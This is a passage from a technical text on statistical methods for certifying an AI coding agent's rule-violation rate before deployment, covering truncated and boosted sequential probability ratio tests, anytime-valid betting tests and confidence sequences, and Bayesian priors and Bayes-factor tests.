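Most companies would rather set a limit on testing. Wald's truncated test runs the SPRT up to that limit. If the SPRT hasn't finished by then, the tester chooses the rate that makes the record more likely. The agent fails if the likelihood ratio is above 1 and passes otherwise.

The forced decisions add errors. *Sequential Analysis Techniques for Correlation Studies in Particle Astronomy* (BenZvi, Connolly and Westerhoff, 2007) gives Wald's bound on them for a version of the test that checks whether cosmic rays arrive from the direction of known objects. A truncated test passes a bad coding agent only if the full test would have passed it anyway, or if the budget ran out while the ratio was between the lower limit and 1. The false-pass rate is therefore at most the original rate plus the chance, for a 2% agent, that the ratio is in that range when the budget runs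 out. The bound on false fails works the same way, with the range from 1 to the upper limit.

Suppose the company caps the test at 523 runs, so that it never takes more runs than the fixed plan. After 523 runs, the ratio is below 1 with five or fewer violations and above 1 with six or more, which is the same cut-off as in the fixed plan. By Wald's bound, each error rate is at most about 9.4%. The bound is loose because it counts some records on which the test had already stopped and others on which the uncapped test would have made the same mistake. Direct calculation gives a false-pass rate of 6.9% and a false-fail rate of 5.4%.

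So the truncated test slightly exceeds both of the company's limits, and it takes 310 runs on average for a good agent and 227 for a bad one. Whether that trade-off is acceptable depends on how strict the 5% limits are. A bigger budget reduces the added errors because fewer tests are unfinished when it runs out. The company could also choose the budget first and then adjust the two limits until the exact error rates are acceptable, as designers of clinical trials often do. But it can't announce the 5% limits of the full test without disclosing that it stops at 523 runs and forces an answer.

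A test with a fixed budget of runs can keep those limits if the tester reports "undecided" when the budget runs out. Every wrong decision in this version would also be a wrong decision in the full test, so neither error rate can rise. With a budget of 523 runs, the test reaches no decision for 14% of good agents and 9% of bad ones.

### Overshoot

Wald derived his limits by assuming that the ratio lands exactly on a limit. In practice it jumps past the limit, and statisticians call the excess overshoot. In the series that failed at run 70, the log ratio went from 1.755 to 3.141, so the ratio ended at 23, above the limit of 19.

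For the coding agent, the overshoot is larger for fails than for passes. The test can pass the agent only after a clean run, which lowers the ratio by only 1.5%, so the ratio ends almost exactly on the lower limit. Fails occur only after a violation, which multiplies the ratio by 4 and often takes it far above the upper limit of 19. This extra evidence makes mistaken fails rarer, so the actual false-fail rate is 3.1%, below the 5% that the company allowed.

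However, this raises the false-pass rate slightly above 5%. Wald's lower limit of 1/19 is 0.05 divided by 0.95, which assumes that 95% of good agents pass. In fact 96.9% of them pass, and the false-pass rate is nearly 1/19 of that share, or 5.06%. The excess is trivial, but false passes are the more serious error for safety, and it shows that the limits don't strictly guarantee the error rates they seem to.

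The two inequalities still guarantee that the actual false-pass rate is at most α/(1 − β), the actual false-fail rate is at most β/(1 − α), and their sum is at most α + β. With α and β both set to 5%, neither rate can exceed 5.3% and at most one can exceed 5%. Legay and Delahaye repeat an example from Younes with nominal limits of 20% and 10%. The guaranteed maxima there are 22.2% and 12.5%, but over 10,000 simulated tests the observed rates were about 17.5% and 8.2%, both below the nominal limits. This is common, which may be why BenZvi and colleagues wrote that the true rates never exceed the nominal ones, but the coding agent example shows that they can.

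There is a cheap repair. Fischer and Ramdas (2025), in *Improving Wald's (approximate) sequential probability ratio test by avoiding overshoot*, point out that the limits 1/β and α, here 20 and 1/20, guarantee both error rates. The reason is worth a moment. For an agent at 0.5%, the expected value of the next multiplier is exactly 1:

0.005 × 4 + 0.995 × (0.98 / 0.995) = 0.02 + 0.98 = 1.

So for a good agent, the ratio starts at 1 and has no tendency to rise or fall on average. By Ville's inequality, the probability that such a ratio ever reaches 20 is at most 1/20. The same argument applied to the inverse ratio covers the bad agent. With these limits, a clean series passes after 198 runs instead of 194, and the false-pass rate drops to about 4.8%. The four extra runs seem worthwhile for a guarantee that holds without approximation.

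These limits are still wasteful on the side where overshoot is large. Fischer and Ramdas recover some of the waste with a method they call boosting. Suppose the ratio stands at 10. A violation would take it to 40, although 20 is enough to fail the agent. If the tester caps the ratio at 20, a violation multiplies it by only 2, and the expected multiplier for a good agent falls to

0.005 × 2 + 0.98 = 0.99.

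The game is now slightly unfavourable, so the tester can raise the multiplier for clean runs until the expected value is back to 1. At this point in the test, a clean run then lowers the log ratio by 0.0050 instead of 0.0152. The ratio stays closer to the upper limit, so the agent may fail sooner, but the chance that a good agent ever reaches the limit is still at most 5%. The tester repeats the calculation at each run, using the current value of the ratio.

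For a test that can also pass agents, Fischer and Ramdas run a second, inverted test alongside the first and boost both. They proved that the combined test keeps both error rates within their limits and never stops later than the test with thresholds of 20 and 1/20. It isn't optimal in Wald and Wolfowitz's sense.

Their simulations used measurements from a bell curve rather than yes-or-no verdicts. In a one-sided version of the test, which can reject a hypothesis but never accept it, boosting reduced the number of observations by between 3.4% and 11.8%, with larger reductions when the two hypotheses were further apart. When the test could either accept or reject, with a false-rejection limit of 5%, the boosted version needed fewer observations than the one with Wald's approximate limits at every setting they tried. Its error rate was also just under the permitted level, whereas the rate with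 Wald's limits was further below it.

Much of this may not carry over to the coding agent. Yes-or-no data come in jumps, and Fischer and Ramdas give an example in which no multiplier uses up the whole allowance. The expected multiplier is at most 0.83 one step below a certain value and more than 1.4 just above it. The saving was small in another of their experiments with yes-or-no data, which sampled from a finite population without replacement. The coding agent's overshoot on passes is also too small to leave much to recover, so any gain would come mostly from failing bad agents a little sooner.

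Fischer and Ramdas themselves advise using the ordinary SPRT with exact limits wherever someone can calculate them, and a computer can do so for yes-or-no verdicts and two fixed rates. For testing 5% against 15%, Novikov and colleagues found that log limits of −2.90 and +2.59 give error rates of almost exactly 5% each. Nearly all of the correction to Wald's ±2.944 is on the upper limit, where the overshoot is. The company would do best to compute exact limits for its own two rates, or to use likelihood-ratio limits of 20 and 1/20 if it wants limits an auditor can check by hand. Boosting is more useful when the hypotheses change as the data come in, because nobody can calculate exact limits beforehand.

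### Two tests and an "undecided" answer

None of these repairs removes the indifference region, and the company may later regret agreeing to one. *Error Control for Probabilistic Model Checking* (Younes, 2006) offers an alternative procedure that limits the chance of a wrong answer for every agent, however close it is to the threshold, but sometimes returns "undecided".

Suppose the company settles on a single threshold of 1.25%, halfway between its two rates. The tester runs two SPRTs on the same verdicts. The lower test compares 0.5% with 1.25%, and the upper test compares 1.25% with 2%. The agent passes if it passes both tests and fails if it fails both. If it passes only one, the result is "undecided".

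To pass, an agent has to pass the lower test, and any agent at or above 1.25% does that at most 5% of the time. To fail, it has to fail the upper test, and any agent at or below 1.25% does that at most 5% of the time. So an agent at 1.3% wrongly passes no more than 5% of the time, and one at 1.2% wrongly fails no more than 5% of the time, which a single test could only achieve with an enormous number of runs. (Strictly, the limits need to be the 20 and 1/20 of the previous pages of arithmetic, or exact ones.)

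The indifference region now determines how often the tester gets no answer. For an agent exactly at 1.25%, the result is "undecided" at least 90% of the time, because the agent fails the lower test and passes the upper one. Outside the region, the result is rarely "undecided". An agent at 0.5% gets that result only if one of the tests is wrong, most likely through a false fail in the lower one, and the tester can set a separate limit on how often this happens.

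The procedure needs more runs than a single SPRT because each of its tests has to separate two rates that are half as far apart. By Wald's formula with 5% limits throughout, the lower test alone takes about 900 runs for an agent at 0.5%, compared with 324 for the single SPRT. For an agent at 2%, the upper test takes about 1,370 runs, compared with 206 for the single SPRT. The worst case is an agent near 1.6%, where the upper test averages about 2,400 runs, or roughly $4,500 at $1.86 per run, and the likely outcome is either a fail or no decision.

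For a company choosing whether to deploy, "undecided" may well lead to the same action as a fail, since the agent stays out of use until someone improves it or pays for more runs. The lower test is then enough, because it limits the chance of deploying any agent at or above 1.25%, and the company can skip the upper test and most of the extra cost. The upper test is worth paying for when a wrong fail also does harm, for instance by sending an agent back to its developers for weeks of rework.

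## Tests that stay valid whenever one stops

The SPRT lets a tester stop early, but only by following its stopping rule. Many testers have no such rule and instead run the agent for a while, look at the results, and then decide whether to stop or do more runs. Anytime-valid methods keep their error guarantee no matter how the tester decides when to stop.

### Why repeated looks go wrong

Suppose a tester recomputes the coding agent's one-sided 95% interval after every run and passes the agent as soon as the upper end is at or below 2%. This amounts to moving down the table of fixed plans until one passes the agent. An agent that breaks the rule in 2% of runs then has about a 13% chance of passing by run 523.

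The figure doesn't level off at 13%. Let K be the number of violations in n runs, and let Z measure how far K is from its expected value, in standard deviations:

Z = (K − nv) / √(nv(1 − v)).

At any one n, Z is rarely outside ±2. The law of the iterated logarithm describes what happens over an endless series of runs. With probability 1,

lim sup Z / √(2 ln ln n) = 1 and lim inf Z / √(2 ln ln n) = −1.

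So Z keeps returning to values near √(2 ln ln n) and −√(2 ln ln n). (*Mathematical Foundations of Probability Theory* (2018) traces the law to Khinchin and Lévy, and its general form to Kolmogorov and Cantelli.) A fixed 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors to each side at every n, while √(2 ln ln n) grows without limit, so the interval misses the true rate infinitely often. A tester who could keep testing indefinitely would eventually pass every agent whose rate is exactly 2%.

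The value of √(2 ln ln n) grows extremely slowly, reaching 1.96 at about 920 runs, 2.1 at 10,000 and 2.3 at a million. This may help explain why the mistake is so common, even among specialists. In *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026) found it in most earlier work on their problem.

A test plan fixed in advance works if testers stick to it. However, *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) points out that researchers who experiment on the internals of neural networks often look at their results after 100, 500 or 1,000 trials and then decide whether to stop, continue or examine the failures. *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (Howard, Ramdas and colleagues, 2018) describes the same habit in companies that compare two versions of a website, where staff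 watch the results continuously and plan little in advance.

People who test agents are tempted to do the same, because every run costs money and the traces arrive one at a time. The 523-run plan doesn't allow for a company running out of budget at run 400, or a manager asking for another 200 runs after a narrow fail. An anytime-valid method allows for both, but it gives a wider interval at any given number of runs, so a tester who would have followed a fixed plan anyway loses precision for no benefit.

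### Betting against the hypothesis

The simplest anytime-valid test is a bet. The tester starts with an imaginary $1 and bets against the hypothesis that the agent breaks the rule in at least 2% of runs. After each run, the tester's wealth changes as follows:

- after a clean run, multiply it by 0.995/0.98 ≈ 1.0153;
- after a violation, multiply it by 0.005/0.02 = 0.25.

If the agent's rate is exactly 2%, the bet is fair. The expected multiplier is

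0.98 × (0.995/0.98) + 0.02 × 0.25 = 0.995 + 0.005 = 1.

At a violation rate v, the expected multiplier is about 1.0153 − 0.7653v. This is below 1 for every v above 2% (at 5%, for example, it is 0.977), so the tester loses money on average. The same bet is therefore valid for every rate in the hypothesis, even if the rate changes from run to run, provided that it never drops below 2%.

The wealth in this game is an e-process, a running measure of evidence against a hypothesis. If the hypothesis is true, an e-process has an expected value of at most 1 at any stopping time, that is, under any stopping rule that uses only the results so far. No such rule can make a fair or losing game profitable on average, so large wealth is evidence that the hypothesis is false.

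Ville's inequality makes this precise. If the wealth starts at 1, never goes below zero and has no tendency to rise, then

P(the wealth ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α.

To see why, suppose the tester stops on reaching $20 or at run N, whichever comes first. The expected wealth at that point is at most $1. The tester has at least $20 in every case where the wealth reached that level, so 20 times the probability of reaching $20 by run N can't exceed 1. This holds for every N, so the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 5%.

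The company can therefore pass the agent when the wealth reaches 20, and the chance of a false pass is at most 5% no matter how often anyone checks the results. If there are no violations, the wealth reaches 20 at run 198. For an agent that breaks the rule in 0.5% of runs, the logarithm of the wealth rises by 0.00818 per run on average, which is the SPRT's average change with the sign reversed. The logarithm must reach ln 20 ≈ 2.996, so the test takes about 2.996/0.00818 ≈ 366 runs on average, compared with 523 for the fixed plan and 336 for the SPRT.

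The tester can also stop before the wealth reaches 20 and still report a valid result. Suppose the money runs out after 92 clean runs, when the wealth is just over 4. For an agent at 2% or worse, the chance of stopping with that much wealth is at most one in four, so the evidence is weak but valid. If another team later funds more runs of the same agent, it can start from 4 instead of 1. After 106 more clean runs the wealth passes 20, at run 198 in total, the same as if testing had never stopped.

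The guarantee holds only if the tester chooses each pair of multipliers before the run it applies to. A tester who tries ten bets on the same record and reports only the one that ended with the most money loses the guarantee. Splitting the initial $1 among the ten bets and adding up the winnings keeps it.

### Choosing the stakes

The multipliers come from the 0.5% rate, which the company considers acceptable. The wealth is the probability of the record at 0.5% divided by its probability at 2%, which is the reciprocal of the SPRT's likelihood ratio. Among all fixed stakes, the ones that give these multipliers make the wealth grow fastest when the agent's true rate is 0.5%.

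These stakes work less well for other agents. The wealth tends to grow only if the rate is below about 1.08%, so an agent at 1.5% may never pass, even though its rate is below 2%. That seems reasonable here, since 1.5% is inside the indifference region. Even stakes designed for exactly 1.5% would need about 4,300 runs on average to resolve such a case.

A tester who has no particular rate in mind can use the data to set the stakes. Fischer and Ramdas describe a version in which the tester estimates the rate from the earlier runs and bets on that estimate in the next run. The bet stays fair because the estimate doesn't use the result of that next run. Another method divides the initial wealth among bets on many possible rates, and the successful bets come to hold most of the wealth. Both methods need more runs than a bet on the right rate.

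### A test that may never end

The company gets an answer only if the agent passes, because the test has no result that fails it. If the agent's true rate is 2%, the wealth reaches 20 at most 5% of the time. Otherwise it shrinks towards zero and the test never ends. In Wald's terms this is an SPRT with β = 0, meaning it never wrongly fails an agent. An agent whose true rate is 0.5% is certain to pass eventually, so statisticians call this a test of power one.

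The limit of 20 keeps the false-pass rate close to 5%. Only a clean run can complete a pass, so the wealth is between 20 and 20.31 when the test stops. Every passing record is therefore between 20 and 20.31 times as likely at a failure rate of 0.5% as at 2%. The passing records have a total probability of 1 at 0.5%, so their total at 2% is between 4.92% and 5%. Fischer and Ramdas explain that when the wealth stops exactly at the limit, as it nearly does here, no test with the same false-pass rate can pass the 0.5% agent in fewer runs on average.

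A budget cap is the easiest way to end the test. If the wealth hasn't reached 20 by the last run the company can afford, the agent doesn't pass. Stopping early this way can never create a false pass, but it does bring back false fails. Direct calculation shows that 17% of agents at 0.5% reach a cap of 523 runs without passing, and 3.8% reach a cap of 844. But bad agents nearly always use the entire budget, and 844 runs at $1.86 each cost about $1,570.

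To stop sooner on bad agents, the tester can also bet against the hypothesis that the rate is at most 0.5%, and fail the agent when the wealth from this second bet reaches 20. The two wealths are reciprocals, so using both bets is the same as running the SPRT with likelihood-ratio limits of 20 and 1/20.

Seen this way, the SPRT tolerates more misuse than Wald's account suggests, because its two guarantees don't depend on each other. If the company ignores a fail and keeps running the agent, the chance that a 2% agent ever passes is still at most 5%. With Wald's own limits of 19 and 1/19, the bound would be about 5.3%.

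### Intervals that hold at every run

A company may want to watch the estimated rate during the test and not only a pass or a fail. For this it needs a confidence sequence, which is a series of intervals, one after each run, that all contain the true rate at once with the stated probability. The idea goes back to Darling and Robbins in 1967. *Confidence Horizons* (2026) puts the difference from ordinary intervals in terms of where the words "for all n" stand. An ordinary 95% interval C(n) satisfies

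for all n: P(v is in C(n)) ≥ 95%,

and a confidence sequence satisfies

P(for all n: v is in C(n)) ≥ 95%.

If all the intervals contain v, so does the one at which the tester stops. Howard and colleagues prove that the two requirements are equivalent, and that the guarantee holds even if the tester chooses a time after seeing the whole series.

**Spending the error over time.** The most direct construction gives each run its own small share of the permitted error δ. The shares must add up to no more than δ. Asiaee uses

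δₙ = 6δ / (π²n²),

which works because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6. Putting δₙ into Hoeffding's bound gives the interval

v̂ ± √( ln(2/δₙ) / (2n) ).

The guarantee holds because the chance that at least one interval misses is at most the sum of each interval's chance of missing. But this sum counts the same error many times. The intervals after 1,000 and 1,001 runs, for example, rest on almost the same data and nearly always miss together, yet the method sets aside a separate part of the allowed error for each.

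**Stitching.** Howard and colleagues avoid most of this waste by dividing the runs into blocks, each twice as long as the one before: run 1, runs 2 and 3, runs 4 to 7, and so on. Each block gets one share of the error, however many runs it contains.

Within a block, a bet does the work. Hoeffding's step from the fixed-sample bound shows that for any positive number s,

exp( s(K − nv) − s²n/8 )

has no tendency to rise. By Ville's inequality, the probability that it ever reaches 1/a is at most a. Taking logarithms, this means that with probability at least 1 − a,

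K − nv < ln(1/a)/s + sn/8 for every n at once.

The right-hand side is a straight line in n. It is close to the best possible bound around one value of n and loose elsewhere, so the method picks a different s for each block and joins the pieces. If the share of block k is proportional to 1/(k + 1)^1.4, the shares have a finite sum, and Howard and colleagues obtain a formula that for yes-or-no verdicts becomes

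v̂ ± 0.85 √( (ln ln(2n) + 0.72 ln(10.4/δ)) / n ).

The ln ln(2n) term matches the rate in the law of the iterated logarithm, and every confidence sequence needs a term of that order. The blocks and shares can otherwise be chosen freely. *Near-Optimal Confidence Sequences for Bounded Random Variables* (2020) notes that no setting is best at all sample sizes, and that shares which shrink too fast, such as 1/2ᵏ, leave almost none of the allowed error for long series, making the later intervals needlessly wide. Howard and colleagues recommend the stitched formula only to people who strongly want a closed form.

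**Betting on every candidate rate.** Waudby-Smith and Ramdas developed a third construction, which Asiaee also uses. The tester places a separate bet against every possible rate m between 0 and 1. With X = 1 for a violation and X = 0 for a clean run, the wealth in the bet against m is

W(m) = Π (1 + λ(X − m)), multiplied over all the runs so far,

where the stake λ may change from run to run but depends only on earlier results. If m is the true rate, the average of X − m is zero and the bet is fair. By Ville's inequality, W(m) then has at most a δ chance of ever reaching 1/δ. The interval consists of all the rates that have not yet lost their bet:

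C(n) = { m : W(m) < 1/δ }.

The coding agent's test is one of these bets, with m = 2% and λ = −0.7653.

For yes-or-no verdicts there is a convenient way to set the stakes. After k violations in n runs, predict that the next run has a chance of (k + 1)/(n + 2) of breaking the rule, and bet accordingly against every m. When the factors are multiplied out, nearly everything cancels, and the interval contains the rates m for which

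C(n, k) mᵏ (1 − m)ⁿ⁻ᵏ > δ/(n + 1).

The left-hand side is the binomial probability of the observed count. A spreadsheet can find both ends. Howard and colleagues trace the example to Ville in 1939.

### What the guarantee costs in width

The table compares the constructions with a fixed Clopper-Pearson interval when exactly 1% of the runs break the rule. All use δ = 5%, and the betting column uses the binomial formula above.

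| Runs | Fixed interval | Spending | Stitching | Betting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0% to 5.4% | 0.0% to 26.9% | 0.0% to 21.0% | 0.0% to 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.5% to 1.8% | 0.0% to 10.5% | 0.0% to 7.5% | 0.2% to 2.8% |
| 10,000 | 0.8% to 1.2% | 0.0% to 4.4% | 0.0% to 3.1% | 0.6% to 1.5% |

Most of the width in the spending and stitching columns comes from Hoeffding's bound, which assumes the largest possible variance, rather than from repeated looks. A fixed Hoeffding interval already extends 4.3 percentage points to each side after 1,000 runs. Stitching makes it 1.5 times as wide, and spending makes it 2.2 times as wide. If the tester spends the error in the same way over Clopper-Pearson intervals, the upper end at 1,000 runs drops from 10.5% to just under 4%. Howard and colleagues also give a stitched formula that uses the observed variance, and it extends about 2.9 points to each side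 here.

The betting interval, which adapts to the low rate automatically, is about twice as wide as the fixed one. This is roughly what one should expect, since one of the sequences that Howard and colleagues computed stays within twice the width of the textbook interval over five orders of magnitude in sample size. In Asiaee's experiments on small image classifiers and on GPT-2, an early language model, betting needed 10 to 30 times fewer samples to certify a claim than Hoeffding-style sequences did.

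Confidence intervals computed from the observed variance are unreliable for rare events unless they allow for error in that variance. Howard and colleagues simulated 1,000 series of 100,000 observations each, with a true rate of 1%. Intervals without this allowance were too narrow and missed the true rate too often. Adding it preserved the coverage guarantee and made the intervals only slightly wider in large samples.

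Every confidence sequence also has a range of sample sizes where it is tightest, and the tester can choose this range in advance. A rough choice is enough. For one common type, the normal mixture, a 95% sequence extends about 3.0 standard errors to each side at the sample size it is tuned for and 3.6 at a hundred times that size.

An interval still takes more runs than necessary to reach a pass or a fail. If no run has a violation, the betting interval in the table doesn't exclude 2% until run 451, whereas the bet designed for 0.5% passes the agent at run 198. The interval takes longer because it must also cover true rates such as 30% or 80%, so some of its bets are on rates that nobody thought likely. A company with two rates already in mind should use the targeted bet for the decision and report the interval alongside it.

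### A radius that is slightly too narrow

These formulas are easy to get wrong, because an interval that fails only after many looks seems fine in a short simulation. Mohandas (2026), in *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models*, proposes an anytime-valid procedure for deciding whether to answer a question. The system draws one answer after another from a language model, and an automatic checker marks each as valid or invalid. The system replies to the user only once it has established that the rate of invalid answers is below a limit. The radius of the interval around the observed rate is

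r(n) = √( ln(2 log₂(2n)/δ) / (2n) ),

and Mohandas credits Howard and colleagues with the bound and states that it holds for all n at once. It resembles their stitched formula, but it is narrower. At 1,000 samples with δ = 5% it is 5.5 percentage points, compared with 6.5.

To see what the difference amounts to, work out the share of the error that the radius implies at each n. By Hoeffding's bound, an interval with this radius misses with a probability of at most

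2e^(−2n·r(n)²) = δ / log₂(2n).

At n = 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, the shares are δ, δ/2, δ/3, δ/4 and so on. Even with only one look per doubling, their sum, δ(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …), is infinite. The exponent of 1.4 in the stitched formula prevents this.

By itself, this shows only that the usual proof breaks down. Hoeffding's bound might be loose enough to leave the claim true anyway. When the true rate is one half, a sharper form of the law of the iterated logarithm settles the matter. Sasai, Miyabe and Takemura (2014), in *A game-theoretic proof of Erdős-Feller-Kolmogorov-Petrowsky law of the iterated logarithm*, state it for a fair coin. Score each toss +1 or −1, let S be the running total, and let ψ be any positive, continuous function that never decreases. Then S reaches √n · ψ(n) infinitely often with probability 0 if the integral

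∫ ψ(x) e^(−ψ(x)²/2) dx/x, from 1 to infinity,

is finite, and with probability 1 if it is infinite.

Now score an invalid answer +1 and a valid one −1. The observed rate differs from one half by S/(2n), so it is too high by at least r(n) exactly when S is at least 2n·r(n). This has the form √n · ψ(n), with

ψ(n) = √( 2 ln(2 log₂(2n)/δ) ).

The exponential in the integral becomes δ/(2 log₂(2x)). Substituting u = log₂(2x), for which dx/x = ln 2 du, turns the integral into

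(δ ln 2 / 2) ∫ ψ/u du, from u = 1 to infinity.

Since ψ is always above 1 and the integral of 1/u diverges, the whole integral is infinite. With probability 1, the intervals therefore miss the true rate infinitely often, so the chance that all of them contain it is zero, not at least 95% as stated in the paper's theorem. Sasai and colleagues note that even a boundary with ψ² = 2 ln ln n + 3 ln ln ln n is too narrow, and here ψ² is smaller for large n, since it is only 2 ln ln n plus a bounded term.

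This may matter little in practice. At any rate other than one half, the variance is smaller, the corresponding integral is finite, and the misses eventually stop. The paper's experiments also allow at most 40 samples per question. At a rate of one half, the exact probabilities of a miss at each n up to 40 add up to less than 2%, so the chance of even one miss is well within the permitted 5%. A rough calculation suggests that this chance would pass 5% only after many millions of samples.

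A more immediate problem is that the experiments can't have used the printed radius with the printed settings, because the reported sample counts are too low. With a limit of 40% on invalid answers and δ = 5%, the radius doesn't fall below 0.4 until n = 17, so no question can qualify for an answer with fewer than 17 samples, even if every sample is valid. Yet Mohandas reports that all the easy questions qualified after 9.3 samples on average. The procedure rejected the hard questions after 6.1 samples on average, but the formula requires at least 7 for a rejection, even if every sample is invalid.

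The radius would be a poor choice for the coding agent even with the mathematics corrected, because it too assumes the largest possible variance. If the agent broke the rule in exactly 0.5% of its runs, the upper end of the interval wouldn't fall to 2% until about run 14,200, whereas the bet takes 366 runs on average.

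## Adding prior evidence or knowledge of the agent's structure

All the tests described so far use only the verdicts on whole runs as evidence about the agent. This takes a manageable number of runs when the unacceptable rate is 2%. But for a rule whose violation would be disastrous, such as never deleting the only backup, a company may want a limit of one in a million, which would take a very large number of runs under any stopping rule. People who stress this problem want the tester to add other evidence, either from before the test or about the steps that lead to a violation.

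### The limits of clean runs

The best record an agent can produce is a clean one. A test that passes agents after n clean runs has a false-pass rate of at least (1 − v)ⁿ, as in the 149-run calculation. For small v, keeping this to 5% requires

n ≥ ln 20 / v ≈ 3/v.

For a limit of one in a million, this is 3 million runs. The argument doesn't depend on why the tester stopped, so it applies to fixed plans, the SPRT and anytime-valid methods. At the prices quoted earlier, 3 million runs cost between $240,000 and $5.6 million, and a single violation would mean doing many more. The target is still reasonable, because an agent that does 1,000 runs a day with a violation rate of one in a million has a 31% chance of breaking the rule within a year.

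This problem first arose in aviation. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a flight computer allowed one failure in a billion ten-hour missions. Testing one copy would take 1.14 million years on average to produce a failure, and testing 10,000 copies at once would take 114 years. Agent runs are short and easy to do in parallel, so the obstacle to testing agents is more often money than time.

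Fixing each fault as it appears doesn't remove the need for long testing either. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, give data from a command and control system. After 40 failures and fixes, the total testing time was 22 times the estimated mean time to the next failure, and after 130 it was 70 times. The ratio rose because the faults that cause the most frequent failures are found and fixed first, so later fixes improve reliability less. A fix can also introduce a new fault, so failure-free runs from before a change of prompt or model are only indirect evidence about the changed agent.

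Littlewood and Strigini also worked out what a long clean record is worth to someone with no earlier knowledge of the system. After any period without a failure, there is only an even chance of another period of the same length without one. The same holds for runs. If every violation rate between 0 and 1 was equally likely beforehand, the chance that the next m runs are clean after n clean ones is

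(n + 1) / (n + m + 1).

So even after 3 million clean runs, the chance that the next 3 million will also be clean is about one half. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that anyone who wants assurance of a very low failure rate must start with strong beliefs and have good grounds for them.

### What a prior is worth in runs

Bayesian statistics makes those beliefs explicit. The tester starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the possible values of v. Bayes' theorem combines it with the record to give the posterior, the distribution after testing. With a uniform prior, which treats all rates as equally likely, the posterior after n clean runs satisfies

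P(v < 2%) = 1 − 0.98ⁿ⁺¹.

This exceeds 95% after 148 clean runs. Other priors give quite different numbers:

| Belief before testing | Chance that v is below 2%, before testing | Clean runs needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|
| All rates equally likely | 2% | 148 |
| The same, plus 99 clean runs already counted | 87% | 49 |
| 10% chance that v is 0.5%, 90% chance that it is 2% | 10% | 339 |

The second prior has a density proportional to (1 − v)⁹⁹. The company could justify this prior with 99 clean runs of the previous version and a good reason to think the new version is no worse. If that reason is mistaken and the new version breaks the rule in 2% of runs, it passes 37% of the time (0.98⁴⁹).

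A good record with earlier products is only limited evidence that a new one will meet its target. Suppose a company has built five agents by the same method, and all five met the target. If all success rates from 0 to 1 were equally likely for the method beforehand, the chance that the sixth agent meets the target is 6/7, or about 86%. Littlewood and Strigini give the general formula as (n + 1)/(n + 2) after n successes out of n. They think it's probably optimistic, because it assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, and nobody has a good measure of similarity for software.

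### The Bayes-factor test

In 2009, Jha, Clarke and colleagues, in *A Bayesian Approach to Model Checking Biological Systems*, turned these ideas into a sequential test for statistical model checking. After each run, the tester computes the Bayes factor

B = P(record | v is below the threshold) / P(record | v is at or above it),

where each probability is an average over the rates on that side, weighted by the prior. The agent passes when B rises above a chosen limit T and fails when B falls below 1/T. The test has a single threshold and no indifference region, and Jha and colleagues proved that it ends with probability 1 for the family of priors they used.

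The 2009 paper's printed formula for the Bayes factor omits the division by the prior odds, so it gives the posterior odds instead. *Bayesian Statistical Model Checking with Application to Stateflow/Simulink Verification* (Zuliani, Platzer and Clarke, 2010) corrects this. For the coding agent, with a threshold of 2% and a uniform prior, the two formulas differ by a factor of 49. With T = 20, the agent passes after 150 clean runs under the 2009 formula and after 16 under the corrected one.

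Sixteen clean runs is very few, and the posterior chance that v is below 2% is still only 29%. The Bayes factor measures how far the runs have shifted the odds, and the uniform prior started those odds at 49 to 1 against v being below 2%. An agent that breaks the rule in exactly 2% of runs has a 72% chance of completing 16 runs without breaking it.

Zuliani and colleagues nevertheless prove that the probability of a wrong answer, averaged over the prior, is at most 1/T, here 5%. Under a uniform prior, most bad agents break the rule in more than half their runs and would almost never complete 16 clean ones. The average false-pass rate is therefore low, even though the rate is very high for an agent that breaks the rule in 2% of its runs. The theorem doesn't guarantee that each agent with a failure rate of 2% or more has at most a 5% chance of passing, which a company may require.

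The main example in the 2010 paper is a simulated fuel controller for a petrol engine whose sensors fail at random. The tested property is that the fuel flow never stays at zero for a full second within the first 100 seconds. With T = 1,000 and uniform priors, the tests took between 2 and 1,626 simulations. Priors concentrated around the true probability cut one test from 710 simulations to 255, but the longest only from 1,626 to 1,463. Testers of a new agent would rarely have such a prior, because choosing it requires already knowing most of what the test is meant to find out.

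### Bayesian intervals

Zuliani and colleagues also estimate the probability itself. The tester chooses a half-width and a level such as 99%, then samples until the interval of that half-width around the posterior mean has at least that much posterior probability. For a half-width of one percentage point, this took 15,205 simulations when the probability was near 36% and 227 when it was near 99.6%.

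The paper compares both figures with a Chernoff-Hoeffding sample size of 211,933, which comes from the loose formula of Hérault and colleagues. The ordinary Hoeffding formula needs only 26,492 samples. Compared with that, the saving falls from a factor of 14 to 1.7 in the first case and from over 900 to about 117 in the second. The large gain that remains for probabilities near 0 and 1 comes mostly from using the exact distribution of yes-or-no outcomes, as the Clopper-Pearson interval also does.

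### Repeated looks at a posterior

Bayesians often say that they can look at the data as often as they like. The posterior depends on the record only through vᵏ(1 − v)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, where v is the violation rate and k is the number of violations in n runs. This expression doesn't include the tester's reasons for stopping, so a tester who planned 148 runs and one who checked after every run reach the same posterior from the same record. Suppose an agent passes when the posterior probability that its rate is below 2% is at least 95%. If the rates of the submitted agents really follow the prior, then at least 95% of the agents that pass have a rate below 2%, under any stopping rule.

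The company's false-pass rate is a different quantity, because it concerns an agent whose violation rate is fixed at 2%. With a uniform prior, the posterior reaches 95% at run 148 with no violations, at run 235 with one, at run 312 with two, and so on. Each of these points comes one run earlier than in the corresponding fixed plan. Checking after every run therefore raises the false-pass rate well above 5%, as it did with those plans.

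The two results are compatible because a uniform prior gives very little weight to rates near 2%, so frequent mistakes there barely affect the average. These mistakes would matter if many real agents were close to the limit, which could happen if developers kept adjusting an agent until it nearly passed. The bet in the previous section avoids the problem by using the record's probability at exactly 2% instead of an average over all bad rates.

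### Assuming the worst prior

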